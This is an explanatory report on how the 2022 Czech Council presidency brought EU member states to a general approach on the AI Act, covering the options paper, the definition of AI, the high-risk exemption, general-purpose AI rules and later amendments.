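# The 2022 Czech EU Council presidency and the AI Act general approach

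## How did the Czech presidency bring the member states to a common text?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The EU adopted it in 2024, after the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which brings together ministers from the 27 member states, agreed on the wording. Czechia held the Council presidency from July to December 2022. The presidency rotates among member states every six months, and the country holding it chairs the Council's meetings and drafts its compromises. On 6 December 2022 ministers adopted a general approach to the Act, which is the Council's position on a proposed law before Parliament has adopted its own. The Council then uses that position as its negotiating mandate.

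### The proposal and the Council's procedure

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021 as a follow-up to its 2020 White Paper on AI, as Pingen notes in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The proposal sorted AI by the risk of each use. It banned a short list of practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems were allowed but had to meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. Annex III listed many of the high-risk uses, such as recruitment and policing. Chatbots and tools that produce deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) faced a lighter requirement to tell people that they were dealing with AI. All other systems faced no new obligations. National authorities would enforce the rules, and a European AI Board would help coordinate their work.

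A presidency sets the agenda for the Council's work on such a proposal and writes the compromise texts, which are redrafts that it circulates to member states for comment. It cannot adopt anything by itself, and the Council cannot make the law without Parliament. Governments expect the presidency to act as an honest broker, although the consultancy Kekst CNC, in a guide to the Czech term, also called the presidency a key tool for promoting national interests.

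In the Council, national officials first negotiate a text line by line in a working party, which for the AI Act was the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society (Telecom Working Party). The text then goes to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, which prepares it for ministers to decide. For a law of this kind, the EU treaties require a qualified majority of at least 55 per cent of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so no government could have stopped the AI Act alone.

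### From Slovenia's draft to the ministers' decision

Czechia started from a version of the Commission's proposal that Slovenia and France had already redrafted. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the note that submitted the final Czech text to ministers, describes the earlier presidencies' work. Portugal held the first meetings and workshops between April and June 2021. Slovenia wrote a partial compromise text covering Articles 1–7 and Annexes I–III, which contain the scope, the definitions, the bans and the list of high-risk uses. It also devoted half a day of an informal ministers' meeting to the Act, where ministers confirmed that they wanted one set of rules across all sectors. France redrafted the rest, Articles 8–85 and Annexes IV–IX, and presented the first consolidated text on 17 June 2022.

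The Czech drafts followed at short intervals.

| Date (2022) | Council document | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | WK 8862/2022 | Options paper on four open issues |
| 5 July | – | Policy debate in the Telecom Working Party |
| 15 July | 11124/22 | Second compromise text; discussion on 20 July |
| 16 September | probably 12206/1/22 REV 1 | Third compromise text, first part (Articles 1–29, Annexes I–IV); discussion on 22 September |
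| 23 September | 12549/22 | Third compromise text, second part (general-purpose AI, Articles 30–85, Annexes V–IX); discussion on 29 September |
| 19 October | 13102/22 | Fourth compromise text; discussion on 25 October and 8 November |
| 18 November | 14336/22 | Coreper sends the final text to ministers |
| 6 December | 14954/22 | Ministers adopt the general approach |

These drafts are numbered in two ways. The Council counts France's consolidated text as the first compromise and the two September documents as halves of the third. *Documents*, a public archive on artificialintelligenceact.eu copied from parliamentary adviser Kai Zenner's collection, numbers the Czech texts from one, so its "1st Proposal" is the Council's second compromise.

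In each round, the presidency invited comments on a narrower range of issues. After the July discussion, member states could comment on the whole text, including everything France had changed, and had until 2 September to do so, according to the Council of the EU's comment form. In late September, the presidency asked for written comments only on the points that mattered most to governments, and it also spoke to governments bilaterally. When the fourth draft came before the working party on 25 October, the invitation covered only "any outstanding issues", according to the Council's cover note to that draft. A draft for Coreper was ready by 3 November, five days before the working party's last discussion.

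On Friday 18 November 2022, the ambassadors in Coreper agreed unanimously to forward the text to ministers without changes. This ended the bargaining, but only ministers could make the text the Council's position. According to the ambassadors' meeting note, quoted by the trade outlet PYMNTS, they were to approve the text and recommend that ministers reach a general approach on 6 December. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2022) states only that the committee "prepared this item for the Council meeting". Some press reports, including Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, understandably but wrongly say that the Council adopted its position on 18 November. Agence Europe later gave the correct date, 6 December, in *EU Council adopts its position on artificial intelligence legislation*.

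### The options paper

The second compromise text grew out of a six-page paper that the incoming presidency issued on 17 June, the day France presented its consolidated draft. The Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) listed four unresolved issues, which did not include general-purpose AI: the definition of AI, the classification of high-risk systems, governance and enforcement, and the exclusion of national security.

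Under each heading, the paper described the disagreement in a paragraph and then offered numbered options. Option 0 usually meant leaving the current text alone. National officials were to name their preferences on 5 July and could combine compatible options. The presidency then wrote the options with the "widest support" into the second compromise, according to the Council of the EU's cover note to document 12549/22.

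This method had clear advantages for a presidency with five months left. Officials had to choose between concrete alternatives, and a government that disliked the current text could see the possible replacements. The method also gave the presidency considerable influence, because it wrote the options and then judged which had prevailed. The cover note does not record how many states supported each option.

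Governance shows how the method worked. Some member states feared that national authorities would lack the staff and expertise to enforce the Act, especially against systems that operate online across borders. Others wanted room for their own national law and circumstances. The paper offered four answers:

- Option 0 kept national authorities in charge, with the AI Board coordinating them and an existing EU procedure for disputes over national measures.
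- Option 1 added practical help: EU testing facilities, a central pool of experts, and an emergency mechanism through which the Commission could fast-track support when three member states asked for it.
- Option 2 strengthened the AI Board, which would advise national authorities as well as the Commission and would have a detailed list of tasks, on the model of the EU's rules for medical devices.
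- Option 3 let the Commission investigate and enforce directly, in well-defined exceptional circumstances and only for systems under Annex III.

The July text included the stronger Board. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers* reported that the Board would now consist only of member states' representatives, with a permanent subgroup for expert input. An earlier French draft, Council of the EU document 8846/22, had put eight independent experts on the Board itself, two each for small firms and start-ups, large enterprises, academia and civil society.

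In its September draft, the presidency added a forum within the Board for the authorities that police the market and for those that oversee certification bodies. In October it gave the Board the task of supporting cross-border investigations, particularly into systemic risks from AI. It also changed the September draft's "may" to "shall" in the article on the expert pool, so the Commission would have to create the pool if the Board asked for it.

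The text ministers received in December combined practical help with a stronger Board. It required the Commission to designate at least one EU testing facility, set up a pool of experts and publish guidance on applying the Act. The summary for ministers mentions neither an emergency mechanism nor any power for the Commission to investigate companies itself.

Direct enforcement by the Commission had evidently attracted less support than other options, since the presidency kept those with the most. The options paper may have contributed to this, because it warned of practical and financial costs only for that option. The 2024 Act later made the Commission directly responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose AI models, and governments returned to central enforcement in 2026 while amending the Act. MLex's *EU countries refine centralized governance in AI Act changes* reported a redraft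 that consolidated the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, and added procedural guarantees for companies. Coreper confirmed a compromise on the amendments on 13 May 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

### Quality or speed

Czech industry thought the presidency was going too fast. On 7 November 2022, the AI platform of the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic, the country's main industry association, joined companies and academic institutions in writing to Ivan Bartoš, the deputy prime minister for digitalisation; Jozef Síkela, the industry minister; and Mikuláš Bek, the minister for European affairs. Their *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022) urged the government to put the quality of the text ahead of the number of files it could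 close during its presidency. The signatories had already commented on the third draft, and they sent the same comments again because they saw no significant improvement in the fourth.

Their main procedural complaint was that the Council was avoiding hard questions by leaving them to implementing acts, Commission measures that set uniform conditions for applying a law. They argued that this would prolong legal uncertainty and slow AI development in Europe. They also wanted the Act to distinguish more clearly between companies that develop AI tools and those that put them to a particular use, and to place the direct legal duties on the latter.

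The letter had a point about implementing acts. The final text left it to an implementing act to determine how the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI, and it allowed other implementing acts to specify which techniques count as AI. In its note to ministers, the presidency presented this as an advantage for general-purpose AI because member states would have the final say on the requirements. That may well reassure governments, but companies still have to plan products without knowing what the rules will be.

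The presidency's reasons for its timetable are harder to establish. The options paper mentions a "declared ambition" to reach a general approach in December but does not explain it. Bartoš told members of the European Parliament on 13 July that the aim was a common position before the end of the Czech term, but Mangin, in *AI, digital ID wallet and cybersecurity of institutions*, reports no argument for that date either. The most likely explanation is the rotation of the presidency, which would pass to Sweden, along with any unfinished text, on 1 January 2023.

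The Council could probably have taken a few more months without delaying the law. Parliament's committees planned to vote in the first quarter of 2023, but Parliament adopted its position only on 14 June 2023. The trilogue, in which the Council, Parliament and Commission negotiate the final wording, could not begin in earnest before then. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022) reported that the Czech presidency was pressing for quick progress while those involved in Parliament wanted to deliberate longer.

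The letter also came late, one day before the working party's final discussion and eleven days before Coreper. Business groups elsewhere in Europe were less critical. On 30 November BusinessEurope (2022), the federation of national employers' associations, praised the Council's work on the definition of AI and on high-risk systems, but added that "more could have been done if time allowed". It still expected the Act to limit the use of AI in Europe significantly.

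### What governments said on 6 December

The Council of the EU's *Udkast til protokol* (2023), the Danish version of the draft minutes, records that ministers approved the text unanimously. In a press release republished as the Council of the EU's *Council of EU* (2022), Bartoš described the result as a "delicate balance" between encouraging innovation and respecting citizens' fundamental rights. His account was favourable, as one would expect from a minister whose government had brokered the deal, and other governments' statements show which parts of the compromise they were least comfortable with.

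Germany supported the text but put a statement in the minutes that certain aspects needed improvement. The statement did not list them but referred to written comments Germany had submitted on 8 November, and Germany trusted that the negotiations with Parliament and the Commission would address them. A dissatisfied government had little to lose by backing the text on these terms, because it could not have blocked the deal alone and those negotiations would reopen the wording anyway.

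Austria also joined the consensus but set out its objections in a two-page statement. It wanted the articles themselves to settle how the Act relates to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Much of the statement concerned regulatory sandboxes, controlled environments where companies test AI under the supervision of public authorities. Austria objected that, under the Council's text, data protection authorities would help set up a sandbox only where relevant, participants could escape GDPR fines, and personal data could stay in a sandbox without a time limit. It also considered the limits on police use of biometric identification too weak.

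Austria also objected to the limits on the Commission's power to extend Annex III. The Commission could add new uses only within the eight areas already on the list. Austria argued that if virtual assistants for consumers turned out to be dangerous, the Commission might have no heading to put them under. It proposed an extra heading for use by vulnerable groups or in situations that make people vulnerable. The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) shows that Austria, still not satisfied, attached another statement when the Council adopted the Act in May 2024.

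The Dutch government was happier with the text. Before the Czech term began, it had told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that a Council deal by the end of the year was ambitious but possible. Afterwards Adriaansens and Van Huffelen (2022), in *Verslag formele Telecomraad 6 december 2022*, reported to the same house that the text met their concerns. In the talks with Parliament, they particularly wanted to keep the duty of certain users of high-risk AI to register, the right to complain to an authority, and the stronger sandboxes. They had not secured a duty to notify citizens about high-risk AI systems. Austria had raised a closely related concern that people refused credit with the help of AI would usually not learn that AI had played a part, or on what grounds.

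According to the Dutch report, every government said it was satisfied with the text, but several named points to raise in the trilogue. These included the definition of AI, the boundaries of the high-risk category in fields such as insurance, and the burden on small companies.

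## What counted as AI, and which systems were high-risk?

The Act could cover only software that met its definition of AI, and systems classed as high-risk would face the heaviest duties. Many governments thought the Commission's definition was too broad, and some worried that the high-risk category was too. The Czech presidency reworded the definition and exempted systems with little influence on human decisions from the high-risk duties.

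### The complaint about ordinary software

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission defined an AI system as software that met two conditions. Its developers had to have used "one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I". It also had to be able to produce outputs for objectives that humans had set, such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. Annex I contained three groups of techniques:

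- machine learning, in which a program learns from data or by trial and error
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which reason from facts and rules that specialists have written down
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (a way of updating probabilities as evidence arrives), and search and optimisation methods.

Almost any program produces outputs for an objective that somebody has set, so what counted as AI depended in practice on the annex, which was broad. On a literal reading, a spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales was AI, because it uses a statistical approach to make a prediction. Its owner would have had no new obligations, since most AI faced none. But an equally simple program that scored people for loans, a use listed in Annex III, would have been high-risk.

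France's consolidated draft had tried to address the complaint by adding references to "learning", "reasoning" and "modelling". According to the Council's June 2022 options paper, many member states still found the definition too broad and ambiguous, notably because it might include simple software that few people would call AI.

Some governments also objected to the Commission's power to update Annex I by delegated act, a measure that amends non-essential parts of a law. Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but cannot rewrite it. The Commission could have extended the whole Act to a new class of software by adding a technique to the annex. Without this power, however, any later change to the list would have needed a new law.

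The presidency offered governments four definitions of AI. They could return to the Commission's wording (Option 0), keep the French version (Option 1), limit AI to machine learning and knowledge-based approaches (Option 2), or limit it to machine learning alone (Option 3). Under the two broader definitions, governments could either keep the Commission's power to update the list of techniques in Annex I or move the list into the article itself, where only a new law could change it. Under the two narrower ones, Annex I would disappear, and the Commission might gain the power to specify the techniques by implementing act.

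The presidency proceeded with Option 2, a middle course, and deleted Annex I. Option 3 would have dealt with the complaint more thoroughly, but it would also have excluded expert systems from the Act, even though they can be used to refuse someone a benefit just as trained models can.

### The definition ministers adopted

The text ministers approved in December required an AI system to be "designed to operate with elements of autonomy". The system had to infer from data and inputs, supplied by machines or people, how to achieve a given set of objectives, using machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, or both. Its outputs also had to influence its environment.

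The third compromise text referred to "a certain level" of autonomy. In October the presidency changed this to "elements" of autonomy, citing clarity and precision, according to the Council of the EU. The old phrase suggested a minimum level that nobody had set. The new one avoids that problem but excludes very little, because in the text, autonomy means the degree to which a system functions without human involvement, and even a thermostat is autonomous to some degree in that sense.

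"Infers" was the more useful word. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, stated that a system was not AI if it automatically carried out "rules defined solely by natural persons". This made it clear to businesses that much conventional software was not AI. In October the presidency also added learning, reasoning and modelling to the recital as typical capabilities of AI. It explained that humans set a system's final objectives, although the system may set intermediate ones itself.

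Deleting Annex I narrowed the definition less than it might seem. The Council of the EU dropped the Commission's third group of techniques as a category but kept much of it in the recitals, which classed Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation methods, and logistic regression (a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome) as machine learning. The Council described learning as the computational process of optimising a model's parameters from data, which arguably includes fitting a trend line in a spreadsheet.

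Governments gained more from the change in the Commission's powers. Article 4 let the Commission specify the technical elements of the two remaining approaches through implementing acts, which a committee of member states would vote on. The note to ministers described this as a power to "specify and update" techniques, but the article did not let the Commission add a third approach.

### Three ways to judge a loan application

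A bank could sort loan applicants with any of three programs. In the simplest, staff write the rules themselves and refuse anyone who missed a payment last year or whose repayments would exceed 40 per cent of income. In the second, an algorithm examines 10,000 past loans and builds a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, by finding the questions and cut-offs that best separate good borrowers from bad ones. In the third, a neural network adjusts a large set of numerical weights until its predictions fit the same loans.

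The final Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" with "varying levels of autonomy" that may adapt after deployment. For explicit or implicit objectives, it infers from its input how to generate outputs. The article itself names no techniques. The bank's programs fare as follows under the three definitions:

| Program | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
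| Rules written by staff | Arguably AI, as a logic-based approach | Not AI | Not AI |
| Decision tree learned from past loans | AI | AI | Normally AI |
| Neural network | AI | AI | AI |

The Council's wording changes the result only for the rules written by staff, as governments had asked. Even for those rules, the boundary is unclear, because the recitals treat expert systems as AI although human experts usually write the knowledge these systems reason from. If the bank's staff wrote 500 rules and bought software that combined them to reach new conclusions, the result would probably be AI, but the same lending policy programmed as a fixed sequence of instructions would not be.

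Ireland raised a related problem in its comments, noting that decision trees can be rewritten as human-made rules. If the bank's staff copied the questions and cut-offs from the learned tree into ordinary code, the new program would treat every applicant exactly as the tree did but look like something a person wrote. The word "solely" partly resolves this, since the cut-offs came from data. An authority would still have to find out how the bank arrived at its rules, which it could not learn from the code alone. The answer becomes less certain if staff round the cut-offs and add a few rules of their own.

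A wrongly refused applicant suffers the same harm from either version. The best defence of regulating only the learned one is that learned systems bring problems of their own. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and a lack of transparency among them. This is a stronger reason to cover a neural network than a short decision tree, which anyone at the bank can read.

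### Outputs that are "purely accessory"

The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as lifts and medical devices. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III. Under the Commission's proposal, every system intended for one of those uses was high-risk, however little it contributed to the outcome. Some member states feared that this would include systems unlikely to cause serious harm.

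One answer was to shorten Annex III or sharpen its wording. The options paper also proposed two versions of an additional test:

- Providers, the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed and put them on the market, would assess their own systems against general criteria for significant risk.
- A system that took the decision itself would always be high-risk, while one that gave information to a human decision-maker would be high-risk only if that information mattered enough to the decision. The presidency thought providers would find this version easier, and suggested existing guidance on medical software as a starting point for judging how much the information mattered.

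The adopted Article 6(3) simplifies the second version. An Annex III system is high-risk unless its output is "purely accessory" to the action or decision and is therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The article no longer includes the rule about fully automated decisions, which was hardly needed because an output that is itself the decision cannot be accessory to it.

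Under the Commission's proposal, a program that ranks job applicants from their CVs, for example, was automatically high-risk because Annex III includes systems intended to analyse and filter applications. Under the Council's text, its provider could try to rely on the exemption by pointing out that a recruiter makes the final choice.

That argument fails if 200 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 20 CVs, because the program has in effect rejected 180 people whom no human considered. The recitals support this conclusion, since the output of a system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal characteristics by automated processing, "should not typically" count as accessory. Ranking candidates by their likely performance is profiling in this sense.

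The provider has a better case if the recruiter reads all 200 applications and draws up a shortlist before checking it against the ranking. The word "typically" leaves room for this. A tool that only translated the CVs for information or filed them would normally not be high-risk, since the recitals list translation and document management as examples of accessory outputs.

The example also shows a weakness in the test. The provider must classify the program before selling it, but the program's influence depends on how the recruiter uses it. One recruiter may use the ranking as a check, while another may follow it without reading any CVs. The text addresses this by defining "intended purpose" as the use the provider has in mind, including the context and conditions described in the instructions and sales material. A provider that advertises a tool for shortlisting therefore cannot later claim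 that it was only a check. The definition does not help much when a provider describes a modest use in good faith but its customers come to depend on the ranking.

The phrase "purely accessory" is also vague. A shortlist is clearly not accessory, but a score that a recruiter glances at among ten other pieces of evidence is hard to classify. To address this, the presidency's text would have required the Commission to adopt implementing acts within a year of the law's entry into force, specifying when an output counted as purely accessory. The high-risk rules would have applied after three years, so companies would in principle have had two years to adjust. Until the Commission acted, however, companies would have had only a few examples to show what the exemption's central term meant.

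Article 6 also did not require a provider that relied on the exemption to record its reasons or inform an authority. A company with a commercial interest in avoiding the high-risk rules could decide that they did not apply, and an authority might learn of this only after something had gone wrong.

### Changes to the list of uses

Alongside the new test, the presidency revised the Commission's list of uses in Annex III. It deleted three uses, all related to policing or border control. In other areas, the Council added two uses and adjusted some existing ones.

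One addition was AI that insurers use to assess customers' risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The presidency put this into the fourth draft in October and described the change as reinserting "some specific use cases", so an earlier Council draft must have included insurance and a later one dropped it. The Council reasoned that badly designed systems could exclude people from cover or discriminate against them. Micro and small companies that built such systems for their own use were exempt, as they were for credit scoring.

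The other addition was critical digital infrastructure, which was listed alongside road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The category covered only safety components, such as a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, and excluded components used solely for cybersecurity.

In employment, the presidency mostly made the wording more precise. The Commission's proposal had covered advertising vacancies and allocating tasks in general. The Council limited these to targeted job advertisements and task allocation based on a worker's behaviour or personal traits. A program that gives each delivery to the nearest driver would therefore no longer be high-risk on that ground, but one that gives the best routes to the drivers it rates highest still would be.

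The Commission also gained the power to remove uses from Annex III. Under its own proposal it could only add them, which had troubled some member states because removing one would have required a new law. The options paper had let governments choose between abolishing the Commission's power to amend the list, leaving it unchanged, or extending it to deletions. The presidency extended it, provided that the systems no longer posed significant risks and that removing them would not lower the overall level of protection in EU law. Parliament or the Council could veto a deletion within three months, or six if either asked for more time. The Commission would have to review the list every two years.

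### What became of the definition and the test

The final definition is worded more like the OECD's revised 2023 definition than the Council's, but some of the Council's changes survived. The list of techniques in Annex I did not return, inference remained the central idea, and a recital still excludes systems based on rules defined solely by humans. The Council's two approaches, machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based methods, moved to the recitals. The Act dropped the power to specify techniques by implementing act and instead requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the definition.

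The Commission published guidelines on the definition of an AI system in February 2025. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. The guidelines exclude basic data processing, traditional programs that follow hand-written rules of thumb, such as some chess programs, and very simple prediction systems, such as one that always forecasts the average. They also exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression, which the Commission considered to be no more than basic data processing. In 2022, by contrast, the governments had named logistic regression as an example of machine learning. Lenders commonly use logistic regression to score applicants, so the exact scope of this exclusion could matter a good deal.

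Article 6(3) kept the Council's idea but not its key phrase. An Annex III system now escapes if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something a human has already done
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews the result
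- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

These conditions are easier to apply than "purely accessory". Lawmakers also made any system that profiles people high-risk, so the CV-ranking program is high-risk even if the recruiter uses it only as a check. A provider that claims the exemption must also document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The final Act kept the Commission's power to delete uses from the high-risk list, and kept life and health insurance and critical digital infrastructure on it, but removed the exemption for small insurers and lenders.

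The 2026 amendments changed neither the definition of AI nor the Article 6(3) test. They simplified registration for exempt systems but kept the duty to register, and authorities can ask for the provider's assessment. Manufacturers benefited more, because AI used in a product only for purposes such as convenience or better performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

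They mainly delayed the duties for high-risk AI. The duties for Annex III systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved the law on 29 June, according to the signed text of 8 July. The law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the law was published on 24 July, and COBALT, another law firm, dated its entry into force to 27 July.

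Lawmakers justified the delay by pointing to missing technical standards and to national authorities that were not yet in place. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They did not publish their first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, until October 2026, and the others were still in preparation.

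Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk AI excessive and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". That is a fair description of the rules for Annex III, where the same systems will face largely the same duties 16 months later than planned. The delay leaves three years and four months between the law's entry into force and its application to Annex III systems, compared with the three years the Council asked for in 2022.

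Some providers will have longer to comply. A provider that has already put a CV-ranking program on the market for private employers when the duties begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design.

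## What did the Council ask of general-purpose AI?

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider intends. The provider of a CV-ranking program knows that employers will use it for recruitment and can test it for that use. But a language model, which produces text in response to written instructions, may have thousands of customers who use it for translation, customer service or hiring. The Council called such products general-purpose AI systems. Under the Czech text, many of them would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but only after the Commission had specified how those requirements would apply to them.

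### A law built on intended purpose

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose AI. It placed the high-risk duties on whoever put a system on the market for a listed use, so the supplier of an underlying model usually had none of them. Engler and Renda (2022) attributed this gap to the proposal's assumption that a single company puts an AI system on the market and answers for it. They described seven other ways companies might divide the work. The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU Can Take On General Purpose AI* called the omission a "major loophole" for some of the largest technology companies.

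Article 52a of Slovenia's partial compromise of November 2021 stated that selling a general-purpose system did not by itself bring the system under the Act. A company that gave such a system a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with one, became the provider and took on its duties. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told the New Statesman that this "dumped all the effort and liability on small downstream deployers". She thought these firms would probably have neither the legal right nor the practical ability to inspect or fix the original model.

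### France's direct duties and the Czech postponement

France deleted Article 52a in May 2022 and wrote three new articles, 4a to 4c. It wanted a fairer balance between the companies that supply general-purpose systems and those that build high-risk products on them, according to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2022). The French draft, the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), covered any general-purpose system that might serve as a high-risk system or as part of one. Such a system had to meet these high-risk requirements directly:

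- risk management (Article 9)
- the quality and handling of training data (Article 10)
- technical documentation (Article 11)
- most of the rules on instructions for use (Article 13)
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

The list left out automatic record-keeping and human oversight, which depend more on how a customer sets up the product. Providers also had to assess their own compliance, affix the CE mark that shows a product meets EU rules, and monitor the system after sale. France's draft replaced references to a system's intended purpose in these rules with references to the system's possible high-risk uses. The provider of a language model would therefore have had to consider recruitment, credit scoring and every other listed use that the model could serve.

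Czechia kept this approach in its July draft but changed it on 23 September. Under the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022), the requirements no longer applied directly to general-purpose systems. Instead, the Commission would have to adopt an implementing act within 18 months of the law's entry into force, specifying how the requirements applied to these systems. The presidency said it wanted to tailor the requirements to their characteristics.

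The redraft also replaced France's list with the whole chapter of high-risk requirements, including record-keeping and human oversight. This made the Czech version broader on paper than the French one, but the Commission could adapt each requirement, and none would apply until it had acted.

### Title IA as ministers adopted it

The three articles formed Title IA of the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022). They covered general-purpose systems, which Article 3 defined as those their provider intended to perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, translation, question answering or video generation. The definition included open-source software. It also put a speech-recognition program in the same category as a large language model, although the model can do far more.

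Under Article 4a, general-purpose systems had to comply only with Article 4b, the Act's bans and its transparency rules. This applied even if the provider sold a pre-trained model that the customer would train further for a particular task. In October the presidency clarified that providers could also take part in regulatory sandboxes and sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

Article 4b contained the duties. The Commission's implementing act had to take account of the systems' characteristics, technical feasibility, and market and technological developments. The Council of the EU's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022) added to this list how different companies contribute to a finished AI product. The note to ministers also mentioned a consultation and a detailed impact assessment, but the article required neither.

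The requirements would take effect only when the implementing act did. The final text applied the same starting point to the provider's related duties, such as self-assessment and CE marking, which the September draft had not done. The final text had no provision for the Commission missing its deadline, so a delay would have left providers without these duties. Member states would vote on the act but Parliament could not veto it, so the Council was asking Parliament to give up its say over most of the detail.

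Even without the implementing act, providers had to cooperate with companies that used their systems in high-risk products and give them the information they needed to comply, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission could specify what that information was.

Article 4c exempted a provider that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith and did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think customers might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse had to take necessary and proportionate steps to stop it. France's version had referred to "statistically significant trends" of misuse, which would have let a provider ignore isolated but serious cases.

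Article 55a exempted small and medium-sized firms from Article 4b. EU rules define these as firms with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. France had exempted all of them, but in September Czechia removed the exemption for firms with partner or linked enterprises, to stop large companies from avoiding the rules through smaller ones. An AI developer with 100 staff, for example, would normally lose the exemption if a large technology company owned a quarter of its shares.

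### A recruitment tool built on a language model

Suppose a large developer sells access to a language model. A software firm with 30 employees uses it to build a tool that scores job applicants from their CVs, and sells the tool to employers. The software firm is the tool's provider. Under the Council's text, the tool is high-risk because recruitment is a use listed in Annex III and the scores are not "purely accessory" if employers rely on them to decide whom to interview. The firm's small size does not exempt it from the high-risk rules, since Article 55a exempts small firms only from the rules for general-purpose systems.

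The firm then discovers that the tool gives lower scores to CVs with women's names. It can measure the difference and change its instructions to the model or hide the names, but it cannot inspect the data from which the model learned the pattern, and it may be unable to retrain the model.

Under the French draft, the developer would have had to consider this risk before selling the model, because recruitment was one of its possible uses. Under the adopted text, it would have had to do so only once the implementing act applied, and only in the form the act required. Until then, the firm could have asked for the "necessary information", but the two companies would have had to agree on what that included.

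The developer could also have forbidden high-risk uses in its terms. Article 4c would then have exempted it from all of Article 4b, including the duty to share information. The exemption would not have applied if the developer knew that recruitment companies were among its customers.

Most cases would have been less clear. Taken literally, the condition on misuse would have made the exemption almost worthless, because the developer of a popular language model always has reason to think somebody might misuse it. On a more generous reading, a standard sentence in the terms and conditions would have been enough to qualify. If the developer later found out about the recruitment tool, it might have had to close the firm's account.

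### Can a provider without a known purpose comply?

Industry wanted general-purpose AI left out of the Act. On 27 September 2022, four days after the Czech redraft, ten industry associations led by the software trade group BSA (2022) called on the EU institutions to reject the proposals. They argued that the rules would impose "virtually impossible" duties on low-risk AI and severely affect open-source development.

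The US government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions*, an informal diplomatic paper from October 2022, argued that a supplier may know little about how and where customers will use its system. Complying with the risk-management rules would therefore be burdensome and "in some cases impossible". The US government wanted the Act to separate the original manufacturer's responsibilities from those of companies that use its product to build high-risk AI. It also opposed any compulsory disclosure of trade secrets. Its comments were still about the wording that Czechia had inherited from France, so the September redraft had already resolved part of its objection.

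The argument is convincing for risk management, because a developer cannot know how much recruiters will rely on a tool that another company builds on its model. The argument is much less convincing for training data, documentation and cybersecurity, where the developer is often the only company able to do the work. A sensible division would give each company the duties it has the knowledge and access to fulfil. The Czech text allowed for such a division but left the Commission to make it.

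Brookings (2022) warned in August that the Council's approach would create legal liability for developers of open-source models, which could discourage public research and strengthen the largest companies. The exemption for small firms would have helped some of these developers, but the adopted text made no general exception for open-source models.

Germany welcomed the new definition but thought it relied too much on the provider's intentions. It asked in the Council of the EU's *DE comments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) who would establish that intention and when. It also asked how to distinguish a system with several purposes from a general-purpose one. If any system with more than one specific purpose qualified for the special rules, few systems might remain under the ordinary rules. The adopted definition still depended on the provider's intention.

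Germany also predicted that providers would avoid Article 4b with a disclaimer such as "Not intended for high-risk uses". The draft already contained the good-faith condition when Germany raised this, and later changes did little to strengthen it. Germany also asked about an employer that used a general image-recognition system to analyse applicants' photographs. Because the employer would be a user, Germany could not see who would ensure that the high-risk requirements were met.

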